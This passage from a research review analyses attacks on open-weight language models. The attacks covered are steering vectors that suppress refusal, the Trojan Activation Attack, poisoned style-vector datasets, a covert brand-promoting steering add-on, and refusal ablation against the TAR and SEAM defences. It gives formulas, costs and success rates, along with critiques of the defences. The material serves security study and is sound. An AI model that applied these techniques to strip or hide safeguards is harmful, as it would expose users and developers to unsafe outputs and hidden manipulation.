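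Xiong and colleagues tried a related fix, adding harmful requests to the data used to build the compliance vector. In a preliminary test, this reduced the damage while keeping the benefit. But Goyal and Daumé's results are a reason for caution, since their vectors also took harmful requests into account and still made jailbreaks easier.

### Vectors taken from a narrowly fine-tuned model

Steering can also produce side effects seen in fine-tuned models. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without telling the user, could make it behave badly on unrelated subjects too, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a steering vector could have the same effect without changing the model's weights.

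They fine-tuned a copy of a model with LoRA on examples of insecure code. Then they ran the original and the copy on the same 6,000 programming requests and averaged the difference in activations at each chosen layer:

$$v_\ell = \text{mean of}\left(h_\ell^{\text{fine-tuned}} - h_\ell^{\text{original}}\right)$$

Adding a multiple of $v_\ell$ to the original model's activations made it answer harmful requests unrelated to code. The table gives the share of replies to StrongREJECT's 313 harmful requests that GPT-4o-mini judged both harmful and coherent.

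| Model | Original | Fine-tuned copy | Original with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Steering also had the largest effect on a second benchmark, HEx-PHI, where the steered models scored between 15.3% and 62.0%. Vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical, risky financial and dangerous sports advice also raised the rate. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code did not produce a comparable rise, so the effect evidently depends on what the fine-tuned model learned. These results include newer and larger models than the other experiments on useful vectors, so the problem is less likely to be confined to old 7B and 8B models.

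Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is more dangerous than the fine-tuning it came from, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because steering's higher rates of harmful, coherent replies come from exaggerating the change that fine-tuning made. A strength of 1 adds the average change at each chosen layer, and at that strength the rate for Qwen3.5-27B was only 0.3%. The rates also depend heavily on the settings. In a separate test of different strengths, the rate for Qwen3.5-27B peaked at 37.4% and fell to 0% once the text became nonsense. At the strength used for the table, that test gave 12.8%, compared with 23.3% in the table.

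The term "emergent misalignment" also covers more than this experiment measured. Betley and colleagues studied how a model answers open-ended questions, and a model with emergent misalignment may still refuse direct requests for harmful help. StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI consist of such requests, so Cao and colleagues mainly measured a loss of refusal.

Their method still matters for the comparison because it turns a fine-tuning attack into an activation intervention. An attacker needs to fine-tune only a private copy, and can then use a vector to apply the effect to an unmodified model, which would pass any check of its weights. But the vector is only as harmful as what the copy has learned. If a fine-tuning defence kept the copy safe, this attack would probably fail too, which is not true of steering with a random direction or an SAE feature.

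Steering can also partly reverse misalignment caused by fine-tuning. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested a version of Llama-3.3-70B that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. Steering it towards honesty lowered its share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

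## Steering vectors planted by an attacker

In most of the cases so far, the person who chose the steering also ran the model. But an attacker can make a vector for other people to run. They can build it into a model they offer to the public, or present it as a harmless add-on for developers to install. Either way, the victim has little reason to suspect that anyone has tampered with the activations.

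### The Trojan Activation Attack

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2024) studied an attacker who adds a steering vector to an open-weight model and releases the result through an API, a web application or a model-sharing platform. The vector acts on every prompt, so the attacker needs no trigger phrase and has no altered prompt to hide from users. The paper first appeared in 2023, and its results are now mainly of historical interest.

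The vector comes from comparing the target model with a "teacher", usually a model without safety training. Llama-2-7b, for example, can act as the teacher for Llama-2-7b-Chat. For a set of prompts $P$, the vector is

$$z = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{i \in P} \left(a_i^+ - a_i^-\right)$$

where $a_i^+$ is the aligned model's activation at one layer for prompt $i$ and $a_i^-$ is the teacher's. The attacked model then computes $x' = x + cz$ at that layer. Since $z$ points from the teacher towards the aligned model, the strength $c$ has to be negative to push the model the other way.

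The formula can't describe every test, because one of the teachers was Llama-2-13b, whose activation vectors have more dimensions than a 7B model's and so can't be subtracted from them. In that test, the teacher presumably supplied only the text of the bad answers, and the activations came from running the target model on that text. That would make $z$ an ordinary steering vector, the average difference between the target model's activations on good and bad answers.

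Wang and Shu attacked four kinds of safety behaviour in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Vicuna-7b:

- truthfulness, measured on TruthfulQA
- toxicity, measured on ToxiGen, a set of statements about minority groups
- bias, measured on BOLD, which asks the model to continue sentences from Wikipedia about people and groups
- harmfulness, measured by refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests

The experiments used two prompt formats. In the open format the model answered freely, and in the choice format it picked between a good answer and a bad one. The table gives each score before and after the attack.

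| Measure | Llama 2, open | Llama 2, choice | Vicuna, open | Vicuna, choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers | 65.5% → 55.3% | 65.1% → 54.1% | 29.4% → 25.2% | 25.2% → 7.8% |
| Toxic answers | 2.7% → 83.0% | 7.7% → 93.0% | 35.3% → 94.4% | 12.9% → 20.6% |
| Average sentiment (−1 to 1) | 0.67 → 0.23 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.33 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.14 |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 75.6% → 48.3% | 76.0% → 23.1% | 81.9% → 1.7% | 95.6% → 54.5% |

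The attack clearly weakened refusal, but the other rows need careful interpretation. The largest drop in truthfulness, for Vicuna in the choice format, came from evasive answers rather than false ones. The attack cut the share of informative answers from 55.2% to 8.0%, and nearly all of the remaining informative answers were true.

The toxicity scores largely repeat the refusal result. In the open test on Llama 2, every reply that was not a refusal counted as toxic, both before and after the attack. Average sentiment is an indirect measure of bias, since replies can become more negative about every group without treating groups differently. Gaps in sentiment between groups are more relevant, and some grew. For Llama 2, the gap between sentences about American actors and American actresses rose from 0.04 to 0.09.

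The last row is based on counting stock refusal phrases, so a useless reply without one counts as a success for the attacker. Wang and Shu acknowledge that some replies were of little practical use. When asked for code to write spam emails, for example, the model gave a plainly poor answer. GCG, an existing prompt attack, also did better on Llama 2, reducing refusals to 16% without directly editing the activations.

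### Whether the attacker could simply fine-tune

Wang and Shu assume that their attacker uses steering because fine-tuning a model takes more money and computing power than the attacker has. That assumption was already doubtful in 2023, when Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning attacks could be cheap.

The assumption is harder to defend now. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) lists the costs of making LoRA adapters that weaken refusal in two models much larger than Llama-2-7b. For gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the researchers spent about $5 on generating training data and $4 on training. For Gemma 4 31B, they spent about $16 and $9.

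Small models cost even less to fine-tune. In *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 harmful examples took 62 seconds on four H200 GPUs, or about 0.07 GPU-hours. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) gives a market rate of around $2 an hour in December 2025 for renting an H100, a slightly older GPU. Even at twice that rate, the run would cost less than 30 cents.

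It isn't clear that the steering attack needed much less compute than fine-tuning. *Trojan Activation Attack* reports in its text that making the vector for the largest Llama 2 model took 74 hours and 51 minutes, but a table in the same paper gives about an hour and three quarters. If the longer figure is right, steering would need more compute than the fine-tuning runs above.

Cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer a steering vector, at least for an attacker who hosts the model. That attacker can also fine-tune the model, abliterate it or add a hidden prompt, and customers can't tell which method was used. Steering has a real advantage only when the victim holds the original weights and can check them, because the attacker can steer the model without changing those weights.

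Wang and Shu propose two countermeasures but test neither. One is a checker that confirms a deployed model contains no additional files. This could help an organisation that downloads a complete package, but not an API customer, who never sees the files, or a developer who installs a vector on purpose.

An attacker could also avoid the extra file by writing the vector into the weights. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026) does this with a vector that makes the model comply, but only when a trigger appears in the prompt. This changes the weights file, so comparing it with the original release would show a difference.

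The other proposal is to build the model so that adding any vector to its activations makes it produce meaningless text. An attacker could then make the model useless but couldn't control what it says. The drawback is that legitimate steering would stop working too.

### A harmless style with a hidden effect

Aidakhmetov and colleagues studied an attack in which the victim installs the vector deliberately. Developers already share steering vectors, and the datasets for computing them, on Hugging Face, and llama.cpp can apply a downloaded vector with a single option. The attacker publishes a vector for a harmless style, such as answering in Spanish or in lowercase letters. The vector produces that style but also makes the model answer harmful requests.

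The attacker hides the harmful part in the dataset. For each style, the researchers started with 20 pairs of texts, each made up of a request that ended with an instruction to use the style and the same request without that instruction. The attack then replaced 4–6% of the tokens, about 120 across the 40 texts, and left the style instructions alone. Most replacements were near-synonyms, such as "concise" for "short" or "message" for "letter", but some were odder, such as "receipt" for "recipe".

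These edits work because of how averaging treats small changes. Let $a$ be the refusal direction reversed and scaled to length 1, so that adding it suppresses refusal. Replacing a word shifts the activation that the text produces, and the shift usually has some small component along $a$ or against it. The attacker keeps replacements that shift the styled texts along $a$ and the plain texts against it. If $\delta^+$ is the shift in a styled text and $\delta^-$ the shift in a plain one, the steering vector changes from $v$ to

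$$\tilde v = v + \text{mean of } \delta^+ - \text{mean of } \delta^-$$

The attacker chose the components along $a$ so that they all add up. The shifts in other directions have no such pattern, so they tend to cancel.

Suppose the activations have only two numbers, the first for the style and the second for the component along $a$. The clean vector is $v = (10, 0)$, which changes the style and does nothing to refusal. If the edits shift each styled text by $(0, 2.5)$ and each plain text by $(0, -2.5)$, then

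$$\tilde v = (10, 0) + (0, 2.5) - (0, -2.5) = (10, 5)$$

The style component is still 10, so the vector produces the style as strongly as before. But its cosine similarity with $a$ has risen from 0 to $5/\sqrt{125} \approx 0.45$, and adding it three times now moves every activation 15 units away from refusal. The new vector is only 12% longer than the old one, so the change is hard to detect from its length.

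The measured values are similar. Clean vectors were almost perpendicular to $a$, with cosine similarities between −0.10 and 0.10. After the edits, the average cosine similarity for each style was between 0.22 and 0.59. In seven of eight cases, the altered vector was between 4% shorter and 20% longer than the clean one.

### How often it worked

Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested four styles (Spanish, French, lowercase and bold text) on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each of the eight attacks three times and averaged the results. With the altered vectors, the models answered 20–55% of harmful requests, 19–51 percentage points more than with clean vectors at the same strength. The attacks didn't require a jailbreak prompt, since the requests were unaltered.

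The strongest result was for lowercase on Llama, where the success rate rose from 4% with the clean vector to 55% with the altered one. This result also varied the most between runs, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The table compares the change in direction with the change in attack success for four of the eight cases.

| Model and style | Rise in cosine similarity with $a$ | Rise in attack success |
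|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, lowercase | 0.47 | 51 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, bold | 0.49 | 44 points |
| Gemma 2 2B, bold | 0.37 | 25 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Spanish | 0.35 | 19 points |

A larger turn towards $a$ generally did more damage, but the relation is loose, since the style and the chosen strength also matter.

A developer who tried out the altered vector on harmless requests would find that it produced the advertised style as well as promised or slightly better. The share of replies in the right style changed by at most 7 percentage points in six of the eight cases. In the other two, it rose by 11 points for Spanish on Gemma and by 8 for lowercase on Llama.

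Lowercase on Gemma is weak evidence that the attack is hard to notice. Even the clean vector produced lowercase text only 14% of the time, so a developer would probably reject it without suspecting an attack. That leaves seven cases to support the claim. The clean vector also raised attack success to 25% by itself, an example of how unaltered vectors can do harm.

A private user who never asks for anything harmful would see no effect. The vector harms a developer who installs it and then opens the model to the public, because anyone who sends a harmful request may get an answer. Each attack took about ten minutes on one A100 GPU. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reports a price of $1.59 an hour for an A100, and at that rate an attack costs about 27 cents.

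These are small models from 2024. The attacker also needs a copy of the target model to choose the replacements. Aidakhmetov and colleagues did not test whether a dataset altered for one model would affect another, so a developer who used texts altered for Gemma to compute a vector for Llama might be unaffected.

### Why ordinary checks find nothing

A careful developer might start by comparing the model's weights with the official release, but they would match exactly.

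The developer could also recompute the vector from the published texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues assume that the attacker invites this by supplying a certificate that anyone can verify by repeating the calculation. The attacker did compute the vector from those texts, so the developer gets the same result. A match proves that the vector came from the texts, but not that the texts are clean. Yan and colleagues noted that steering libraries lack digital signatures and hashes. These would stop someone from swapping a file after publication, but an attacker can still sign their own dataset.

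Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for entries that were harmful or seemed to have been tampered with. It flagged all 128 openly harmful requests in a control group and none of the clean texts, but only 17 of the 960 altered ones. Eleven of those 17 came from a single request, to explain how a refrigerator works to a ten-year-old. The attack had replaced "refrigerator" with nouns that looked alarming in a request mentioning a child. An attacker could run the same screen first and redo the texts it flagged. Each of the other altered texts is harmless on its own, and the harm appears only when their activations are averaged.

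Another option is to compute the steering vector with a robust average, which gives less weight to points far from the centre. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*. They corrupted steering datasets in cruder ways, by inserting random text, swapping labels or replacing some pairs with examples of a different behaviour. Steering still worked well until 10–20% of the pairs were bad. Beyond that, pairs from a different behaviour did the most harm, because they could add that behaviour to the vector. The robust average removed most of the effect. It was less reliable when the intended and inserted behaviours had similar directions, as with seeking wealth and seeking power, since it sometimes discounted the genuine examples.

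The defence's 10–20% tolerance is a share of examples, while the attack's 4–6% is a share of tokens. The attack allowed at most five replacements per text, so its total of about 120 must touch at least 24 of the 40 texts. A robust average is good at discounting a minority of strange examples, but this attack shifts most of the examples slightly in a coordinated way. Anderson and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, and their defence seems poorly suited to it.

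A simpler comparison, between the two texts of each pair, might catch the attack. In the original dataset, the two were identical apart from the style instruction. To push them in opposite directions, the attack generally has to edit them differently, and a program would find the mismatches. A developer could also rebuild the styled texts by adding the instruction to the plain ones, which should cancel most of the shift. Aidakhmetov and colleagues do not discuss either method. Neither would work on a dataset whose pairs were never meant to match, such as one that contrasts polite letters with rude ones.

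Aidakhmetov and colleagues recommend testing the vector on harmful requests, which is a more general check. With success rates of 20% or more, even a short test would usually reveal the problem. A model that answers one harmful request in five has about a 1% chance of refusing 20 randomly chosen ones in a row.

### Removing the refusal component

A developer who suspects a vector can also try to repair it. The defence in Aidakhmetov and colleagues' paper takes the refusal direction $r$, with length 1, and removes the vector's component along it:

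$$v_{\text{def}} = v - (v \cdot r)\,r$$

This is the refusal ablation formula, but applied to the steering vector instead of the model's activations. The difference is important. Ablating the activations destroys the model's own signal to refuse, while cleaning the vector protects that signal:

$$r \cdot (h + \alpha v_{\text{def}}) = r \cdot h + \alpha\,\big(r \cdot v - (v \cdot r)(r \cdot r)\big) = r \cdot h$$

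The last step uses $r \cdot r = 1$. However strong the steering, the activation's component along $r$ at that layer is the same as it would be without steering. In the toy example $r = (0, -1)$, so $\tilde v \cdot r = -5$ and

$$v_{\text{def}} = (10, 5) + 5 \times (0, -1) = (10, 0)$$

which is the clean vector again.

In practice the recovery is incomplete. Aidakhmetov and colleagues measured it as

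$$\frac{\text{success with altered vector} - \text{success with repaired vector}}{\text{success with altered vector} - \text{success with clean vector}}$$

and found an average of about 82% over the eight cases. For an altered vector that raised attack success from 4% to 55%, a recovery of 82% would leave it at about 13%. The repair changed the share of replies in the right style by no more than 9 points, and it had little effect on clean vectors, so a developer could apply it to every downloaded vector as a precaution.

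*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* gives some independent reason to expect this to work. The paper tested ordinary steering vectors combined with a simple prompt attack on six models. In five of them, a vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how much the vector changed attack success. In the sixth, a 3B version of Qwen, it explained almost none. Removing the vectors' overlap with the refusal direction consistently reduced their effect on safety.

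An attacker who knows about the defence might try to keep the cosine similarity low. Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested this for the lowercase style on Llama by rejecting any edit that raised the similarity above a set limit. Attack success was 5.7% with a limit of 0.10, barely above the clean vector's 4.3%, and only 8.3% with a limit of 0.30. This is encouraging, but the test covered one style on one model, and the attacker still targeted the direction the defender was monitoring.

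### What the repair would miss

The guarantee covers one direction at one layer, but work by Wollschläger and colleagues and by Joad and colleagues suggests that refusal involves several directions.

Suppose an attacker aims at a second refusal direction $s$, also of length 1, with $r \cdot s = 0.5$. The planted component is $-s$, and the defence turns it into

$$-s - (-s \cdot r)\,r = -s + 0.5\,r$$

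The component of this along $s$ is $-1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = -0.75$. Three quarters of the push against $s$ remains, although the vector is now perpendicular to $r$ and would pass any check of its cosine similarity with $r$. Nobody seems to have tried this attack, so we don't know how much harm it would do. A defender could make it harder by computing $r$ from a wide variety of refused requests, or by removing several directions at once, at the risk of damaging the style.

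The repair would also do little about vectors that weaken refusal without pointing away from the refusal direction. Korznikov and colleagues found SAE features of this kind that are almost perpendicular to that direction, so removing their small component along it would barely change them.

Nor does an attacker have to target refusal. Wang and Shu's vectors also attacked truthfulness and bias, and Yan and colleagues built a steering add-on that advertises. Its stated purpose is to make a model refuse harmful requests more reliably, and it does. But it also contains a second vector that promotes a brand, and a small trained component that decides which of the two to add:

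$$h' = h + \alpha\,\big(g\,v_{\text{brand}} + (1 - g)\,v_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

The value of $g$ is 1 when the activations look like those of a consumer question and 0 otherwise. With the add-on, Llama 3.1 8B mentioned Coca-Cola in response to 97.8% of neutral consumer questions, up from 26.7%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose from 84% to 98%, as they did with an honest version of the add-on. Across five models and six brands, the models named the promoted brand in 62% to 100% of their answers and refused harmful requests more often than they did without the add-on.

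A developer who tested this add-on on harmful requests would be satisfied with the results. Removing the refusal component would make the add-on worse. Because $v_{\text{refusal}}$ is computed in the same way as the refusal direction, the removal would delete most of the useful part and leave the advertising in place. Yan and colleagues report that a different defence, which checks for abnormal changes to the activations while the model runs, cut the add-on's success rate by 80% in the configuration they tested.

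Because the add-on makes a decision for each input, it has to be a small program and not just a list of numbers. Sharing steering files also carries a more basic risk, because four of the eight libraries in Yan and colleagues' audit can run arbitrary code when they load a file. With those libraries, an attacker may not need a specially built vector, and analyzing the vector's direction would not reveal what else the file does.

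## Defences against fine-tuning, tested without fine-tuning

Developers protecting open-weight models have mostly prepared for attackers who retrain them. Two prominent fine-tuning defences, TAR and SEAM, shape what happens when someone runs gradient descent on harmful examples. Refusal ablation uses no gradient descent, so neither defence was built to stop it. Kuo and colleagues tested both against ablation and found that it almost completely defeated SEAM but got past TAR less often.

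### TAR: rehearsing the attack

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) comes from Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. It rehearses the attack during the defence's own training. At each step, a program fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will be less harmful. The training looks for

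$$\min_\theta\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $A(\theta)$ is the set of weights that a simulated attack $A$ produces from $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ means the average over several kinds of attack. $L_{\text{TR}}$ measures harm after the attack, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. The second term protects ordinary use:

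$$L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log p_\theta(x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Its first part keeps the model good at predicting harmless texts $x$. Its second part keeps the residual stream on those texts, $h_\theta(x)$, close to $h_0(x)$, the value before this training began.

Calculating exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a long attack would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. Suppose a model has one weight, $\theta = 2$, and the simulated attack lowers it to 1.4. If raising the weight from 1.4 would reduce the harm, TAR raises the original weight, say to 2.3. If the next attack also subtracts 0.6, the weight will end at 1.7 instead of 1.4.

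The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximise the attacker's training loss, it rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then came back down. Rewarding the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over many words worked throughout the attack, and they used this version to restrict knowledge. For refusal, they used a loss called DPO, which rewards a model for giving a refusal a higher probability than a harmful answer.

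The knowledge version of TAR resisted fine-tuning much better than the refusal version. The knowledge version was meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct fail multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%. The undefended model scored 70.5%. With TAR it scored 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% across 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack. Its score on questions about other subjects fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. With the refusal version, the average attack success rate across five fine-tuning attacks was 63.9%, against 72.5% for the ordinary model, and the MT-Bench score for answer quality fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Kuo and colleagues later tested the refusal version with ablation.

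Tamirisa and colleagues limited their claims to attackers who fine-tune. Even against these attackers, the protection depends on how they fine-tune, and other researchers have since broken both TAR and SEAM by varying the fine-tuning.

### SEAM: making harmful training backfire

SEAM takes a different approach, which is to let the attack proceed but make it ruin the model. It comes from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, a different group from the one behind *IDEEA*. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient of the loss on harmless ones. SEAM's central term is their cosine similarity:

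$$L_{\text{trap}} = \frac{g_a \cdot g_b}{\lVert g_a \rVert\, \lVert g_b \rVert}$$

Minimising it turns the two gradients in opposite directions. An attacker's training step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g_a$, where $\eta$ is the step size. For a small step, the loss on harmless answers becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\,(g_a \cdot g_b)$$

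If $g_a = (3, 1)$ and $g_b = (-2, 0)$, then $g_a \cdot g_b = -6$. A step with $\eta = 0.1$ lowers the harmful loss by about 1, as the attacker wants, but raises the harmless loss by about 0.6. Repeating such steps makes the model worse at harmless tasks.

The full loss adds two terms:

$$L = L_{\text{unlearn}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{refuse}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{trap}}$$

$L_{\text{unlearn}}$ pushes the model away from harmful answers, so that an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more in taking them. $L_{\text{refuse}}$ trains the model to refuse harmful requests, which also keeps the unlearning from damaging the model before anyone attacks it.

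In Wang and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7b, the defended model stayed safe under weak fine-tuning attacks but lost much of its general ability under strong ones. At the strongest setting, its average on general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. They counted an attack as successful only if the model became harmful and stayed above 30% on those tests, and none of their attacks met both conditions. The trap also worked when they trained it on seven categories of harm and the attacker used the others.

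### Three other defences

RepNoise trains a model to make its internal representations of harmful text resemble random noise, which leaves less information about that text for later fine-tuning to use. Vaccine disturbs the model's representations during safety training, so that it learns to keep giving safe answers when fine-tuning shifts those representations. Booster searches for weights from which training on harmful data makes little progress.

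### What the losses leave open

An attacker who uses ablation calculates new weights directly from two averages, without training the model. TAR's harm term measures the model only at weights reached by simulated fine-tuning, so it doesn't test how the model behaves at the ablated weights. The retain term doesn't test this either, because it covers only harmless text in the unedited model.

SEAM constrains the angle between two gradients, but ablation doesn't have to follow either of them. In the example above, suppose the edit changes the weights by $\Delta = (0, -1)$. The harmful loss changes by $g_a \cdot \Delta = -1$ and the harmless loss by $g_b \cdot \Delta = 0$, so the attacker gains as much as before without harming the model. If the gradients were exactly opposed, every small change that helped the attacker would hurt the model. But ablation is a large change, and gradients measured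 at the starting point predict its effects poorly. Booster has the same weakness, because it limits what training steps achieve from one starting point.

RepNoise and Vaccine are more likely to offer some protection, since they act on the representations themselves. Vaccine trains the model to stay safe when something disturbs its activations, but it prepares the model for the kind of shift that fine-tuning causes, whereas ablation deletes a whole component. RepNoise would help only to the extent that it also hid the difference between harmful and harmless requests, because the attacker measures that difference. A defence can't easily remove the difference altogether, since a model has to distinguish the two kinds of request somewhere to refuse one and answer the other.

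*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) shows that a learned behaviour can disappear when a model's refusal direction is ablated, unless the training took ablation into account. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker in reply to certain prompts. After ordinary training, the model wrote the marker in 78.31% of replies, but in only 0.14% once he had ablated the refusal direction. When he simulated ablation during training instead, the model wrote it in only 0.55% of replies before the real ablation and in 99.98% after it. A marker is much simpler than a safety policy, so the experiment doesn't show that a safety policy would respond in the same way.

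### Ablation against the defended models

Kuo and colleagues applied TAR and SEAM to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and then abliterated one layer at a time. They made 96 edited versions of each model, varying the layer and strength of the edit, and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. A HarmBench classifier judged the replies.

The table gives attack success rates on three sets of harmful requests. "One edit" is a single edited version that the researchers picked in advance using separate requests. They did not report that figure for the undefended model. Where two tables in the paper disagree, this one shows both figures.

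| Requests | Defence | No attack | One edit | Best of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | – | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | – | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 62% or 68% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | – | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 33% or 77% |

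SEAM reduced harmful answers when the model was not under attack, but did little against ablation. TAR held up better, especially on BeaverTails, but not in every model family. On a Gemma model with about a billion weights, ablation raised the TAR-defended model's rate of harmful answers on BeaverTails from 5% to 76%, not far below the 93% for the undefended model.

Kuo and colleagues also tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of a compliant reply and lets the model continue. This changes neither the weights nor the activations directly. On the 8B model, it added only four points for either defence on BeaverTails. It had a larger effect on smaller models and when combined with ablation. For a 3B Llama with SEAM, prefilling alone reached 20%, ablation alone 41%, and the two together 80%.

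*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (2026), which appears to be the ICML version of this study, concludes that current defences have not moved beyond shallow alignment. The results for SEAM support that conclusion better than those for TAR.

### How far to trust the numbers

Counting the best of 96 attempts favours the attacker, because the rate without an attack comes from a single attempt. It also makes a false success more likely, because the judge can err on any of the 96 replies. If the judge marked 1% of safe replies as harmful, and its errors were independent, 96 safe replies would produce at least one false success 62% of the time.

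This objection does little to weaken the SEAM results on BeaverTails and AdvBench, where a single edit chosen in advance reached 58% and 84%. On HarmBench the single edit reached only 8%, but the best of five chosen in advance reached 90%. For TAR on BeaverTails, the single edit raised the rate by only one point, so the increase from 5% to 26% depends on making many attempts. An attacker with the weights can make that many attempts, but must then work out which replies are useful.

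The conflicting TAR figures are harder to resolve. On HarmBench, ablation added either 4 points or 48. The higher figure is more plausible because, in another of the paper's results, the best of five edits chosen at random from the 96 reached 52%, and the best of all 96 must do at least as well. Even for SEAM, the paper gives ablation success rates of 23%, 38% and 43% in different places for the 1B Llama on BeaverTails.

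The abstract also says that success rates were below 10% before the attacks, but TAR's rate on HarmBench was 29%, four times the undefended model's, so something had evidently gone wrong with this copy of the defence. Kuo and colleagues trained both defences themselves instead of attacking the original developers' models. For TAR they used 750 training steps, each with a simulated attack of 4 to 16 steps. TAR's original refusal version used 100 training steps with attacks of 64 steps. They also trained SEAM for longer than the original, and on a different dataset. The results therefore test the two methods as other people might apply them, and the original models could have done better or worse.

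TAR's apparent resistance may also come partly from damage to the model's general abilities. TAR lowered MMLU accuracy from 68.0% to 47.4%, while SEAM lowered it to 63.0%. After ablation, the TAR model's answers to ordinary instructions also moved further from the reference answers, whereas the undefended and SEAM models' answers moved closer. A model that writes worse answers may produce fewer replies that a judge counts as harmful. In their own benchmark, Hossain and colleagues limit how much an attack may reduce a model's abilities, for the related reason that a badly damaged model can comply with a request without giving a useful answer.

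A second experiment by Kuo and colleagues compares ablation with a fine-tuning attack that used 1,000 training examples, a tenth of them harmful. Ablation against TAR succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 26% in the first experiment, possibly because a different model judged the replies and a different selection of BeaverTails requests was used.

| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success of fine-tuning | Success of ablation |
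|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| Vaccine | 56.8% | 79.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |

Booster, which is not in the table, lowered the success rate of fine-tuning to 71.8%. Young summarises the ablation results as 79% to 98% for the defended models.

The ablation figures again seem to come from the best of many edits, so they can't be compared directly with the fine-tuning figures. Comparing rows is more informative. SEAM barely reduced the success of fine-tuning, the attack it was designed to stop, so its failure against ablation is weak evidence that a working fine-tuning defence would also fail.

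TAR and Vaccine are better test cases because they did resist fine-tuning, lowering its success by 26 and 20 points. They also lowered the success of ablation, by 16 and 20 points, so some of the protection seems to have carried over, although not nearly enough to make either model safe. RepNoise, by contrast, lowered the success of ablation by 12 points and that of fine-tuning by less than one.

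### A gap for attacks without training

Kuo and colleagues call ablation an inference-time attack, but they applied it as a permanent change to the weights. In the grid at the start of this report, their attack belongs in the lower left cell, for changes to the weights that an attacker calculates directly. The experiment therefore compares attacks that involve training with one that doesn't, rather than attacks on the weights with attacks on the activations.

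As with abliteration of the whole model, a program could make the same change as this edit to the activations while the unedited model runs, and the replies would be the same. The success rates in the table should therefore also hold for ablation in the activations, provided it acts on the same layer in the same way.

These results can't be extended to every activation intervention, because Kuo and colleagues did not test steering vectors, SAE features or ReFT. Steering vectors are at least similar to the refusal direction in that they are calculated without using the defended model's gradients. ReFT does use them, and this study doesn't show whether a fine-tuning defence would stop it.

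*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, presented at ICML 2026, comes closer to testing the activations. Its premise is that someone who runs a model on their own computer may not need to change its weights. One of the study's two attacks combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other was what its abstract calls "representation-level refusal ablation". The abstract contrasts representation-level attacks with weight-level ones, which suggests that the researchers removed the refusal direction from the activations at run time. The term doesn't confirm this, because Kuo and colleagues also describe ablation as an inference-time attack.

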